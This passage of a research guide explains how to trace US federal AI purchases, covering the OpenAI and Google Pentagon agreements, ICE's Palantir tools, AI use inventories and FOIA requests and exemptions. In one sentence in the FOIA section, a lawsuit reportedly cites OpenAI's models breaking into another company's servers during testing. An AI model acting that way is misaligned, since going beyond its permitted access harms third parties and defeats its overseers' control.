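- The White House budget office told GAO that it had no specific guidance on OTAs. It advised agencies to report each one according to the type of funding it most resembled.
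- The Treasury told GAO that agencies should not report OTAs to USAspending, because they fall outside the law's definition of a federal award.

Both readings are defensible. The Treasury's reading is closer to the law's wording, since OTAs are by definition neither standard contracts nor grants, but the budget office's better fits the law's purpose. GAO suggested that Congress settle the matter by adding OTAs to the list.

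GAO found the records of the $77.5 billion on a public website, so it is misleading to call the money "secret spending", as some politicians do (for example, in the Office of Congresswoman Maggie Goodlander's *Goodlander backed bipartisan bill to crack down on corruption*). However, anyone who checks only USAspending will miss these records.

#### The Stop Secret Spending Act

Congress has been working on a fix, the *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The Senate passed its version, S. 872, on 10 June 2026. The House passed H.R. 2069 on 20 July, and the Senate received it the next day.

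It is unclear whether the act has become law. PolicyRisk's *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025*, a page on a bill-tracking site, labels H.R. 2069 "Became Law" but gives no signing date or public-law number. Another tracker, QuorumCivic's *Congress demands federal agencies reveal hidden spending deals*, lists it as having passed both chambers. The trackers may be right, or they may have confused two bills with the same name. Both chambers must pass the same bill before it can go to the president, so passing S. 872 in one and H.R. 2069 in the other would not be enough. It is safer to treat enactment as unconfirmed until a public-law number is found.

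Even if the act became law this summer, it would make little practical difference to someone searching in December 2026. According to PolicyRisk, the Treasury would have three years after enactment to set up automatic reporting of OTAs to USAspending. If that wasn't ready after one year, the Treasury would have to post a list of all OTAs from the previous fiscal year. That list would not be due until summer 2027.

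The act would also require an annual report on how much award spending has no public data and why, such as classification. The report could give outsiders their first official estimate of this spending, although a total would not show how much of it was for AI.

### OpenAI's agreement, field by field

An announcement and a database record can differ widely, as they do for OpenAI's agreement with the CDAO (HQ0883-25-9-0012). The table compares them with the announcement and record for Google's agreement (HQ0883-25-9-0013). The figures come from HigherGov and its *HQ08832590013*, which reproduce the Pentagon's announcements alongside the database records.

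| Item | OpenAI, announced | OpenAI, recorded | Google, announced | Google, recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total value | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998, later $1,999,999 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Obligated at signing | $1,999,998 | About $2.0 million | $1,999,998 | About $2.0 million |
| Start | June 2025 | 16 June 2025 | July 2025 | 15 July 2025 |
| End | July 2026 | 15 June 2026, later 15 June 2027 | July 2026 | 14 July 2027 |
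| Main place of work | Washington area | Las Vegas, Nevada | Washington area | Reston, Virginia |
| Funding office | Not stated | HQ0287 | Not stated | HQ0883 |
| Record last changed | Not applicable | 31 March 2026 | Not applicable | 15 August 2025 |

#### The value

The announcement explains most of the difference in value. The agreement has a $200 million ceiling, of which the Pentagon committed $1,999,998, or 1 percent, at signing. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* (2025) correctly describes it as a "potential" $200 million agreement.

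The $200 million ceiling is missing from the record. The field that should hold it shows about $2 million, so HigherGov describes the agreement as 100 percent funded. The office may have entered the obligation in the wrong field, or the signed agreement may have provided for only $2 million of work, with $200 million as the limit on what later modifications could add. Google's record has the same pattern, so a one-off typing error is unlikely, but we would need the signed text to choose between the two explanations.

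As a result, a search for awards worth more than $100 million will miss both agreements. The recorded values for the two companies total about $4 million, compared with $400 million for the announced values. The $4 million is the better estimate of what the Pentagon had committed under these agreements when the records were last changed.

The identical opening sums also suggest that the CDAO used a standard starting amount and did not price each company's work separately.

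#### The extra dollar

The potential value of OpenAI's agreement has risen by one dollar since the original award. A dollar doesn't pay for any meaningful work, so the change was probably made for an administrative or legal reason. It may have corrected a rounding error or been a token payment that accompanied new terms. Readers can't tell which from the record, but they can tell that the agreement was modified. A later section examines the text of the modifications that The Intercept obtained.

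The record's last-change date, 31 March 2026, shows only when someone last edited the database entry. The edit could concern the 27 February amendment for classified networks, the extra dollar, the new end date or a correction to another field.

#### The end date

The announced completion date was July 2026, but the record now gives June 2027. HigherGov shows that OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end on 15 June 2026 and that the Pentagon later extended it by a year, so the announced date was about right at the time.

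Google's record has a similar mismatch, probably for a different reason. The record already listed July 2027 as the end date when it was last modified in August 2025, a month after the agreement began, and HigherGov shows no extension. The CDAO may have set a two-year term from the start and announced only the expected end of the first phase. There is evidence of an extension only for OpenAI's agreement, though a researcher who saw only the two current end dates might conclude that the Pentagon had extended both.

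The extension shows that the Pentagon wanted to keep the agreement open for a second year. It is weak evidence that the Pentagon was pleased with the work, because an extension can also mean that a project is late.

#### The place of work

The Las Vegas entry in OpenAI's record conflicts with both the announcement and the record's own description. It also doesn't match the company's address, which the announcement gives as San Francisco. The simplest explanation is that the location field is wrong or contains an address OpenAI used for some other purpose. The field is not good evidence that OpenAI works with the military bases near Las Vegas.

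Google's record lists Reston, which is in the Washington area. This is consistent with the announcement, but the announcement also gives Reston as the company's location, so the record may only show where Google Public Sector has its office.

#### Fields that matter because of the law

The OpenAI and Google records both list the agreement as competed, and competition is one of the two requirements for a follow-on production award without a new competition. If the Pentagon decides that either company has also completed its prototype successfully, it can probably buy more from that company directly.

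Both records also show significant participation by a nontraditional contractor and no funding from outside the government, so the Pentagon probably justified the agreements by the companies' nontraditional status rather than by cost sharing.

The funding offices differ, so another part of the Pentagon may have supplied OpenAI's money. This is a reason to name both offices when requesting documents.

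The announcements leave unclear whether OpenAI received one $200 million award in 2025 or two, but the agreement numbers offer some evidence. OpenAI's June agreement number ends in 0012, and Google's July agreement number ends in 0013. If the office numbered its agreements in order, it made no second OpenAI award between them. This makes it somewhat more likely that the CDAO was counting the June award in its July announcement. Searching for the numbers that follow, starting with HQ0883-25-9-0014, could rule out a later OpenAI award.

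### Why the dollars say little about deployment

The $2 million in OpenAI's record could have paid for very different things. At a hypothetical $20 per user per month, it would cover about 8,300 people for a year. At a hypothetical $400,000 per engineer per year, it would pay for five engineers for a year and might not give anyone at the Pentagon access to a model. The record describes the work only as developing "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "warfighting and enterprise domains".

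OpenAI was more specific in a blog post on the day of the announcement. According to GovCon Wire, the company mentioned healthcare for service members, analysis of acquisition data and cyber defence. OpenAI chose which examples to publicise, and the record neither confirms them nor rules out others.

Purchases through resellers, separate contracts and free licences could also give thousands of staff access to a model without changing the $1,999,999 obligation in this record.

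A large award can also lead outsiders to overestimate how widely a product is used. The Army gave Microsoft a production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, but had obligated only about $1.4 billion by April 2025. After technical problems and delays, the Army cut back the programme and was planning a new competition for the next version.

Better evidence of deployment would be the number of user accounts, the networks on which a model is available, or usage figures from the platform that hosts it. OTA records have no fields for any of these.

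## Searching solicitations, sole-source justifications and AI inventories

Award records have little room for detail, but agencies describe many purchases more fully in other public documents. An agency may publish a draft description of the work it wants done, and if it buys without competition, it usually has to explain why in writing. Most civilian agencies must also publish an inventory of the AI they use. Outsiders can often learn the purpose, deadline and vendor from these documents, and sometimes the price.

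| Document | Where to find it | What it can reveal | How it differs from the signed agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information | SAM.gov, under contract opportunities | What the agency thinks it needs | It may never lead to a purchase |
| Solicitation and draft statement of work | SAM.gov | Tasks, deadlines, service standards | The parties can change all of it before signing |
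| Justification for limiting competition | SAM.gov, around the time of the award | Scope, price, schedule, officials' reasons | Officials write it to defend a choice, and it has no contract clauses |
| Budget request | The department's budget page | Planned spending by programme | Congress can change it, and it seldom names a vendor |
| Privacy impact assessment | The agency's privacy page | What personal data a system holds and who sees it | It describes the system, not the vendor's duties |
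| AI use inventory | The agency's AI page | Vendor, purpose, outputs, some safeguards | It is the agency's own summary of a use |

### Papers that come before an award

In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted to replace its investigators' case-file system, which runs on software from Palantir, a data-analysis company. ICE asked the industry for information, received over fifty responses and watched some companies demonstrate their products. It then announced that it expected to buy from Palantir without competition.

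That notice included some likely contract terms. Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone* reports one of them, a one-hour limit for help desk responses. It also reports that ICE chose Palantir mainly because the company promised to finish within ten months and its competitors needed 18 to 24.

Plans like this can change before anyone signs. *TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA* (Smith, 2026) describes an ICE notice of a plan to buy data analytics from Thomson Reuters Special Services without competition. ICE withdrew the plan in August 2026 after companies responded to it, but the same company won the work in September through a different procedure.

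A draft can also describe something the agency never buys. *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026) reports that ICE cancelled a competition for a visa-screening system and moved the system to Foundry, a Palantir product. The justification of 7 October 2026 gives no price or schedule, so the cancelled competition is a poor guide to what ICE is paying.

Sole-source justifications are useful because they show how the agency defined its need. In its justification for the case-file system, ICE (2019) found other companies with similar experience but ruled them out because they could not support the Palantir software it already had, a test that would make almost any incumbent the only possible source.

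Records about one vendor may also reveal something about another. Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, used records about LexisNexis, a seller of personal data, to show that ICE wanted to put that data into a Palantir system.

### ICE's purchase of ImmigrationOS

ImmigrationOS is Palantir software for choosing whom to arrest, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and managing deportations. An outsider can work out many details of the purchase without seeing the contract.

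The first document is ICE's *Investigative Case Management - Additional Capabilities* (2025), a notice on SAM.gov. Its title mentions neither Palantir nor ImmigrationOS, but the description names ImmigrationOS and its three functions. The notice also gives the numbers of an existing order (70CTD022FR0000170) and the modification that added the work (P00006). It lists "Urgency" as the legal ground for avoiding competition. The notice went inactive after 30 days, so a search limited to active notices would now miss it.

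The written justification states the price. ICE put $30 million towards the first five and a half months of a two-year effort, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*, which follows the document closely. ICE argued that Palantir's software already processed the necessary data and had security approval, which can take months to get. Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025) quotes ICE's claim that Palantir could build a prototype "in less than six months."

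The award data are available from HigherGov and from Voidly (2026), a site that republishes USAspending records. GovContractFinder's *Investigative Case Management (ICM) Immigration OS Continued Support* (2025) reproduces a second notice, from that October. Together they give this timeline:

| Date | Event | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 September 2022 | Palantir's order for case-file support begins | Up to $95.9 million |
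| 11 April 2025 | Modification P00006 adds ImmigrationOS | $30 million |
| 17 April 2025 | ICE publishes the justification notice | |
| 25 September 2025 | The prototype is due, and ICE pays for continued work | $29,898,236 |
| 26 September 2025 | HigherGov's copy of the order was last updated | $139.3 million obligated, of a possible $159.4 million |
| 10 October 2025 | ICE posts the notice for the continued work | |
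| 2 April 2026 | Voidly's copy of the order was last updated | $150.7 million obligated |
| 5 May 2026 | A new Palantir order begins | $86.3 million |

The possible value of the 2022 order rose by $63.5 million in three years. The two ImmigrationOS payments total $59.9 million, so they probably account for most of the rise. Much of the money in the $159 million order pays for the older case-file system, so it would be wrong to call the whole order an ImmigrationOS contract.

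The records can also mislead researchers through a competition label and a mistyped order number. HigherGov lists the order as "full and open competition", with one bid. GovContractFinder applies the same label to the September 2025 work and adds that all businesses could bid, although ICE wrote in its notice for that work that Palantir was the only possible source. The label probably carried over from the 2022 order. The order number in the second notice, as reproduced in OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support*, is missing a zero. An exact search for the correct number would therefore miss the notice, but a search for "ImmigrationOS" or Palantir's company identifier should find it.

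ICE wrote in the second notice that ImmigrationOS "is currently being deployed", which is reasonable evidence that Palantir had delivered something by then. What happened after the spring of 2026 is less clear. The old order's recorded end date was 4 May, and the new order began the next day. HigherGov describes the new order as modernising case management for ICE's deportation branch. The office and company are the same, so it may well continue ImmigrationOS, but its description doesn't use the name. It falls under a wider purchase agreement, possibly the one in GovDash's *Limited Sources Justification DHS Wide Palantir Blanket Purchase Agreement*, a notice that doesn't state the agreement's value.

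These papers leave out most of the details needed to support a claim about safeguards, such as how accurate the software must be, how long ICE may keep the data and whether Palantir can refuse any use. Those details would be in the contract. The watchdog group American Oversight has gone to court over Palantir records. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir awarded $30 million to build ImmigrationOS surveillance platform for ICE* (2025) keeps a dated list of documents and news reports about the system, which is useful now that the original notice is inactive.

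### Budget papers and privacy assessments

Award data can show which parts of a budget request to read. HigherGov lists three accounts that supplied about $36.8 million of the 2022 Palantir order. ICE's main operating account provided $17.5 million, an immigration fee account $14.3 million, and a programme for foreign students and exchange visitors $5 million. Someone who read only the main operating account's request would miss over half of that sum. The list doesn't show which account paid for ImmigrationOS.

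A privacy impact assessment is often the closest public substitute for a contract's data terms. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, found that the government never published the legally required assessment for ELITE, a Palantir app that helps ICE officers find people to deport. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app comes standard on officers' phones. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former Homeland Security official, said ELITE had not gone through the usual privacy process.

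### Government-wide offers from GSA

Because GSA negotiates prices for the whole government, one announcement may cover many purchases. In August 2025 GSA announced that each agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 through its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. In September 2026 it announced a second agreement, lasting 27 months from 1 October.

The commercial terms of the second agreement are mostly public. According to GSA, agencies get 50 percent off usage, with no minimum order or spending commitment. They can buy directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the agreement ends on 31 December 2028 and that the licences agencies now get free normally cost $15 per user per month. OpenAI also says it does not train its models on business data from ChatGPT Enterprise.

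Much less is public about safeguards. GSA's release says the agreement incorporates "GSA's AI terms and conditions" to help protect government data, but doesn't quote them. Neither announcement says whether OpenAI's public usage policy applies to agencies. OpenAI adds that customers keep "the protections associated with the eligible services they choose", so two agencies buying under the same agreement may have different protections. To learn which protections apply, an outsider would need to know which product each agency ordered and see the order itself.

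The spending databases could miss a great deal of use because of the free licences. OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT under its earlier agreements. At the normal price, a million licences would cost $180 million a year.

### What the AI inventories record

A 2020 executive order required agencies to list their AI uses, and Congress later wrote that requirement into law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the questions they must answer. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told each agency to post a spreadsheet on its website by 28 January 2026. Each entry covers a use of AI, not a purchase, so one contract can support several entries.

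The form has fields for the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, when it went into operation and whether it handles personal information. It also has fields for the vendor's name, the security-approved system the AI runs on and a link to any public privacy assessment.

OMB released the combined inventory on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of them were in pilots or in operation.

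Both outlets put the previous year's total at 1,757, which makes the increase 105 percent. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives about 2,133, which would make it 69 percent. Some of the growth may only reflect better reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the cause was "probably both" new uses and better reporting, "and also NASA". NASA's list had grown sharply.

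#### What agencies may leave out

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish AI inventories, so these inventories do not cover the Pentagon's frontier AI agreements. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system and most research, whether basic or applied.

Agencies can also report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. These uses make up much of what people do with ChatGPT, so an agency with thousands of users may have only a few general lines in its inventory. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* goes beyond the requirements by including a separate file of estimated licence counts for these uses.

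An agency may withhold an entry for the same reasons it could withhold a document under FOIA. It may not withhold one to avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest.

### The rules for high-impact AI

OMB has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must also monitor the system for harm, train its operators, and provide a fail-safe and a way to appeal. OMB told agencies to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the rules by 3 April 2026.

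There are exceptions for limited pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. OMB's table of deadlines exempts only the intelligence agencies from this, so the Pentagon apparently has to publish these summaries even though it doesn't have to publish an inventory.

Most of the safeguard questions are multiple choice, so a "yes" to testing shows that the agency claims to have tested the system, but not how or with what result. Admissions of missing safeguards are better evidence, because an agency has little reason to invent them. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found several in the entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that checks people's faces and fingerprints against government records. Officers had used the app since May 2025, but in January 2026 ICE had not finished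 its impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process.

Agencies decide for themselves which AI uses are high-impact. Law enforcement uses are presumed high-impact, but officials can overrule that presumption. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, did so for 49 of its 238 AI uses, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*.

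ELITE is one of the 49. In the tool's entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS reasons that the AI only extracts addresses from documents such as warrants, and that officers check the results before acting. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* describes a much broader tool. According to an ICE user guide that the outlet obtained in January 2026, officers can use a map of potential targets, open a file on each person and see a score for how reliable the address is. An ICE officer testified that the team would choose an area densely marked on the map over a house with a low score.

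Both accounts can be accurate if DHS was describing only the ELITE app's language model, but then the inventory leaves out the features that matter most to the people on the map.

### Errors and disappearing entries

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 early inventories, and two included systems that were not AI. The form has improved, but the answers still depend on who fills it in. For example, DHS's inventory didn't mention Palantir until January 2026, although ICE had used the company's software for over a decade.

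Entries can also change without explanation. *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (FedScoop, 2026) compared DHS's January inventory with a July revision, which came more than three months after OMB's deadline. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a high-impact identity tool for travellers and deleted its answers about safeguards. ICE had reclassified a licence-plate tool as a pilot, which can exempt it from the rules, and deleted its answers too. The January version listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but the July version listed a start date of June 2025.

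Researchers should save each version and note its date. Dates can differ even between files on the same page. On the page for the EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), the Excel file is dated 4 May 2026 and the plain-text version 7 April.

### Linking an entry to a contract

A contract number is the best link between an inventory entry and its contract. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) asked agencies for one if a contractor had developed the AI, but the 2025 form asks only for the vendor's name. For an older system, the 2024 entry may have the number.

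When there is no number to search for, a distinctive name is the next best search term. The ELITE user guide doesn't name the app's developer, but 404 Media found the app's full name in a $29.9 million September 2025 addendum to a Palantir contract. The amount and month match ICE's second ImmigrationOS payment, and DHS names Palantir as the vendor in the inventory. This is strong evidence that ICE paid for work on ELITE through order 70CTD022FR0000170. Searching for variants of a name also helps, since DHS uses "Lead" in the entry's title and "Leads" in its text.

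However, DHS gives ELITE's start date as 7 June 2025, more than three months before the addendum. The April modification probably paid for the early work, because it covered "Targeting and Enforcement Prioritization", but this is a guess, since ICE's notice of the modification doesn't mention ELITE.

If only the agency and the vendor match, the link is a guess. The January inventory also lists a Palantir tool that helps ICE sort incoming tips. ICE may have bought it through the same order, through another contract or as part of a larger software licence, and the shared vendor doesn't show which.

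An inventory entry may not identify the model inside a product. ICE's entry for a tool that screened job applicants' résumés lists OpenAI's GPT-4, but the ELITE entry lists only "commercially available large language models", so identifying the company behind them requires another source.

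## Requesting a contract under the Freedom of Information Act

Spending records, solicitations and inventories rarely contain a contract's terms, so an outsider usually has to request the contract itself from the agency under FOIA. The act gives anyone a right to a federal agency's records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Much of what the public knows about the wording of the Pentagon's frontier AI agreements comes from one such request. But the process is slow, and the agency may black out the most important passages.

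### Writing the request

A request has to describe the records well enough for an employee who knows the subject to find them. An award number does this better than a description. In *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064*, Cox asked the Pentagon for the contracts, statements of work, invoices and any sole-source justification under a single award to Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems. He had first asked the Navy, which referred him to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Writing to both the contracting office and the funding office at the start may avoid such a referral.

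For OpenAI's agreement with the CDAO, the core of a request might read:

> I request the complete executed text of other-transaction agreement HQ0883-25-9-0012 with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, including every attachment, every signed modification, and every document the agreement incorporates by reference, up to the date of your search. Please include the signature page of each modification and exclude drafts, proposals and emails.

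The words "incorporates by reference" matter because the limits on use may be in a separate policy that the agreement only cites. Asking for records up to the date of the search covers modifications the requester hasn't heard of. Excluding drafts saves the agency work and avoids an argument over whether it may withhold them. It also leaves out the negotiating history, which a requester can ask for separately.

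Combining a contract request with a search of officials' email is probably a mistake. American Oversight's *Complaint* (2026), from the watchdog group's suit over Palantir records, reproduces a request that did so. It asked several agencies for officials' emails with Palantir, emails containing words such as "Foundry" and "Thiel", and all contracts with the company. When the group sued ten months later, only one of the five agencies, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had produced anything. It had released 619 redacted pages, all in response to the part about contracts.

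Requesters can also exclude classified material, which removes one cause of delay. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) does this in a suit over the government's new framework for reviewing AI models before release. The group wants the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the terms of their participation, but not the classified benchmarks.

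FOIA covers only agency records. If the Pentagon buys Claude through a prime contractor, the contract between that company and Anthropic may exist only in the two companies' files, which FOIA doesn't cover. A request is still worth making, because an agency that received a copy normally has to treat it like any other record.

Before filing a request, a requester should check whether the contract is already in the agency's online reading room. Agencies must post records that people have requested three times, but compliance is uneven. Arkin testified that in 2021 GAO found weaknesses in how several agencies handled such disclosures, and that its recommendations to the housing department and the Veterans Health Administration were still open in March 2026.

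#### Fees and expedited processing

Journalists pay only for copying, and the first 100 pages are free. Other requesters may have to pay for search time, but anyone can ask for a fee waiver by showing that the records would add significantly to public understanding of the government and that the request isn't mainly commercial. Stating the most one is willing to pay helps avoid delays, because an agency may pause its response deadline while it settles a question about fees.

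Requesters can ask the agency for expedited processing, which moves their case ahead of others. People whose main activity is informing the public can qualify by showing an urgent need to tell the public about something the government is doing. The agency has ten calendar days to decide. If it agrees, it must process the request "as soon as practicable", which isn't a fixed date.

Protect Democracy gave three reasons why its request was urgent. A law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September, developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, and OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers during testing in July. The expiry date is probably the strongest reason, since Congress had to act by then, whereas the pace of releases would justify expediting almost any request about AI.

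The group sent its requests on 7 August 2026 and sued on 1 September, the 17th working day. This was before the ordinary deadline but after the ten-day deadline for deciding on expedited processing. A requester can sue over a missed expedited-processing deadline alone.

### Deadlines, appeals and when to sue

An agency has 20 working days to decide on a request. In "unusual circumstances", such as a large volume of records or the need to consult another agency, it can take ten more. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2013 that the agency's decision must state what it will release, what it will withhold and why, and how to appeal. An acknowledgement with a tracking number doesn't count as a decision, though the agency can decide first and send the documents later.

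The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the military, seems to have followed these deadlines closely. According to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026), the newsroom made its request on 31 July 2026. Counting from that day, the ordinary deadline was 28 August, and a ten-day extension would have ended on 14 September, allowing for Labor Day. The fund, which represents the newsroom, sued the next day, 15 September.

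Agencies often miss these deadlines by months. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received American Oversight's request on 2 July 2025, so its 20 working days ended on 31 July. It claimed an extension on 4 September, five weeks after that deadline.

What a requester can do next depends on whether the agency has answered:

- **It has refused or redacted.** The requester normally has to appeal within the agency before suing. The agency must allow at least 90 days for this and then has 20 working days to decide.
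- **It has missed the deadline and made no decision.** The requester can sue at once. Lawyers call this constructive exhaustion, because the law treats the requester as having used up the agency's own procedure.
- **It has decided late, but before the requester sued.** The requester usually has to appeal after all.

An appeal is useful even to a requester who expects to sue, because an agency can fix some mistakes more easily than a court can. The requester can point out that attachments are missing, that the agency searched the wrong office, or that it redacted a clause the company has already published.

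### What a lawsuit adds

In court, the agency must justify what it withholds, and the judge doesn't have to accept its conclusions. Requesters don't have to explain why they want the records.

The most immediate benefit of a lawsuit is often a schedule. The two sides file regular status reports, and if they can't agree on a pace, the judge can set one. A narrow request still helps at this stage because agencies often propose about 500 pages a month. At that rate, 400 pages of contracts would take less than a month, while 5,000 pages would take ten.

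The agency must also explain its redactions. It normally does this with sworn statements and a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which lists each withheld passage with the exemption and the reason for withholding it. American Oversight asked the court for such indexes along with the records. An index can reveal part of what a contract covers, since an entry such as "testing requirements, two pages" shows that the contract has such requirements.

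Judges may also read the unredacted text in private, but they don't have to, and many rely on the agency's statements if those are detailed enough. Even if the agency explains its withholding poorly, the judge may not order release. Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024) describes a journalist's suit for records on the military's use of AI, in which the Pentagon withheld 5,000 pages under an exemption for critical infrastructure. The judge found that the Pentagon had not adequately explained how the exemption applied, but denied both sides' requests for a ruling and left them free to try again, so the Pentagon could write a better explanation.

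Freedom of Information Act suits can last for years. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the National Security Agency over its AI records in April 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *ACLU Sues NSA, Defense Department for AI Spy Program Records* (2024). Fourteen months later, Mealey's *Parties* (2025) reported on two suits over AI at the Pentagon and the NSA, probably including this one. Both sides were still negotiating over the requests or waiting for the agencies to finish releasing records.

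A requester who wins a court order, or whose lawsuit prompts the agency to change its position, may recover legal costs. But someone has to pay the lawyers until then, so newsrooms often work with nonprofit groups, as The Intercept and The War Horse did.

### The vendor's chance to object

A contract usually contains information from the company, so the agency may have to notify the company before releasing it. A 1987 executive order requires this notice if the agency may have to disclose information that the company has marked as confidential or that could cause the company substantial competitive harm. The company then has a reasonable time to object and must explain its reasons, but the agency makes the decision.

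If the agency overrules an objection, it has to give the company written reasons and advance notice of the release. The company can then sue to stop the release, in what is called a reverse-FOIA case. Even when the company doesn't sue, the notice process can add weeks, and a request covering OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic may require four separate consultations. Filing a separate request for each company keeps the slowest consultation from delaying the others.

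Agencies normally tell the requester when they send this notice. The requester can ask for the undisputed pages in the meantime. The requester can also send the agency evidence that the company has already disclosed some of the information, since the company has little reason to mention those disclosures itself.

### The exemptions that matter for AI contracts

An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and it must normally mark each redaction with the exemption it relies on. Fully blacked-out pages are worth challenging because it is unlikely that every heading and standard clause in a contract is exempt. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions* describes a release of such pages by an Air Force laboratory that had paid more than $100,000 to a company providing generative AI services.

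Since 2016, the law has also let agencies withhold most exempt information only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects. This foreseeable-harm rule doesn't apply when another law forbids disclosure.

#### Exemption 1: classified information

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. A requester can argue that the official who classified the information lacked the authority, that it doesn't fit an allowed category, or that the government has already officially released the same information. Judges defer heavily to military and intelligence agencies on the likely damage from disclosure, so these arguments seldom succeed when the agency's claim is specific and well explained.

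A company's own statements generally don't make a contract clause public for the purposes of Exemption 1, because only an official disclosure by the government counts. If OpenAI describes its red lines in a blog post, the matching clause is still not public in this sense. A Pentagon statement quoting the clause would be much better evidence of official disclosure.

#### Exemption 3: secrecy under other laws

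Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. For OTAs, the most important such law is 10 U.S.C. § 4021. When a company seeks an agreement, this law protects its proposal and supporting documents, as well as business plans and technical information it submits in confidence. The protection lasts five years from the day the Pentagon receives the information. The Pentagon can also rely on it for prototype agreements.

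Section 4021 protects what a company submitted, but not everything the parties later signed. If the Pentagon uses it to withhold an agreement's usage terms, the requester can ask which submission the terms came from. The Pentagon has a better case when the agreement reproduces part of the proposal. A similar law for standard contracts stops protecting a proposal once the contract incorporates it, but section 4021 has no such exception. Proposals from the summer of 2025 will lose section 4021's protection in the summer of 2030, although other exemptions may still apply.

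Another law lets the Pentagon withhold unclassified information that would reveal weaknesses in its critical infrastructure. The Pentagon probably used this law to withhold the 5,000 pages in the journalist's case. To invoke the law, it must determine in writing that the information qualifies and that the public interest in disclosure doesn't outweigh the reasons for secrecy. A requester can ask to see that determination.

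#### Exemption 4: confidential business information

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company. Until 2019, courts usually required the agency to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

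The case began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received through the food stamp programme. The court ruled six to three that the stores' figures were exempt. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

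The decision made it easier to withhold prices, discounts and technical methods in AI contracts. What remains in dispute is how it fits with the 2016 foreseeable-harm rule, which didn't apply to the newspaper's older request. Judges have read the rule in two ways:

- A federal judge in California decided in 2019 that the interest at stake is confidentiality itself. Disclosure always destroys confidentiality, so on this reading the rule adds almost nothing.
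- A federal judge in Washington decided the same year that the agency must explain how disclosure would harm the company's economic or business interests. The federal appeals court in New York took a similar view in *Seife v. FDA* in 2022, although it found that the agency had shown enough harm.

The second reading seems better, because Congress presumably meant the rule to have some effect. It also helps requesters seeking usage terms, because a company can easily explain how a rival would exploit its prices but would have more trouble explaining how a rival would exploit a sentence forbidding domestic surveillance. The company might still say that its other customers would demand the same promise.

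Requesters can also argue that the government didn't obtain a negotiated clause "from a person", because its own officials helped to write it. Courts have treated negotiated terms inconsistently. The argument is strongest for clauses the Pentagon drafted, such as "any lawful use" language, and weak for a company's price list.

If OpenAI has published a contract clause, it can't easily claim that it keeps the clause private. But publishing one clause doesn't make the rest of the agreement public, and a company may choose to publish the clause that makes it look best.

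#### Exemption 5: drafts and internal advice

Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal discussions that came before a decision, so that staff can give candid advice. It could cover a memo in which a Pentagon lawyer compares two versions of a surveillance clause, but it shouldn't cover a signed agreement, which records the decision.

The agency will also find it hard to use this ground to withhold drafts it has sent to the vendor. The exemption applies to communications within or between agencies, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that it doesn't cover communications with outside groups pursuing their own interests. A company negotiating a contract is such a group. The agency may still claim that the company's edits are confidential under Exemption 4.

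#### Refusing to confirm that a record exists

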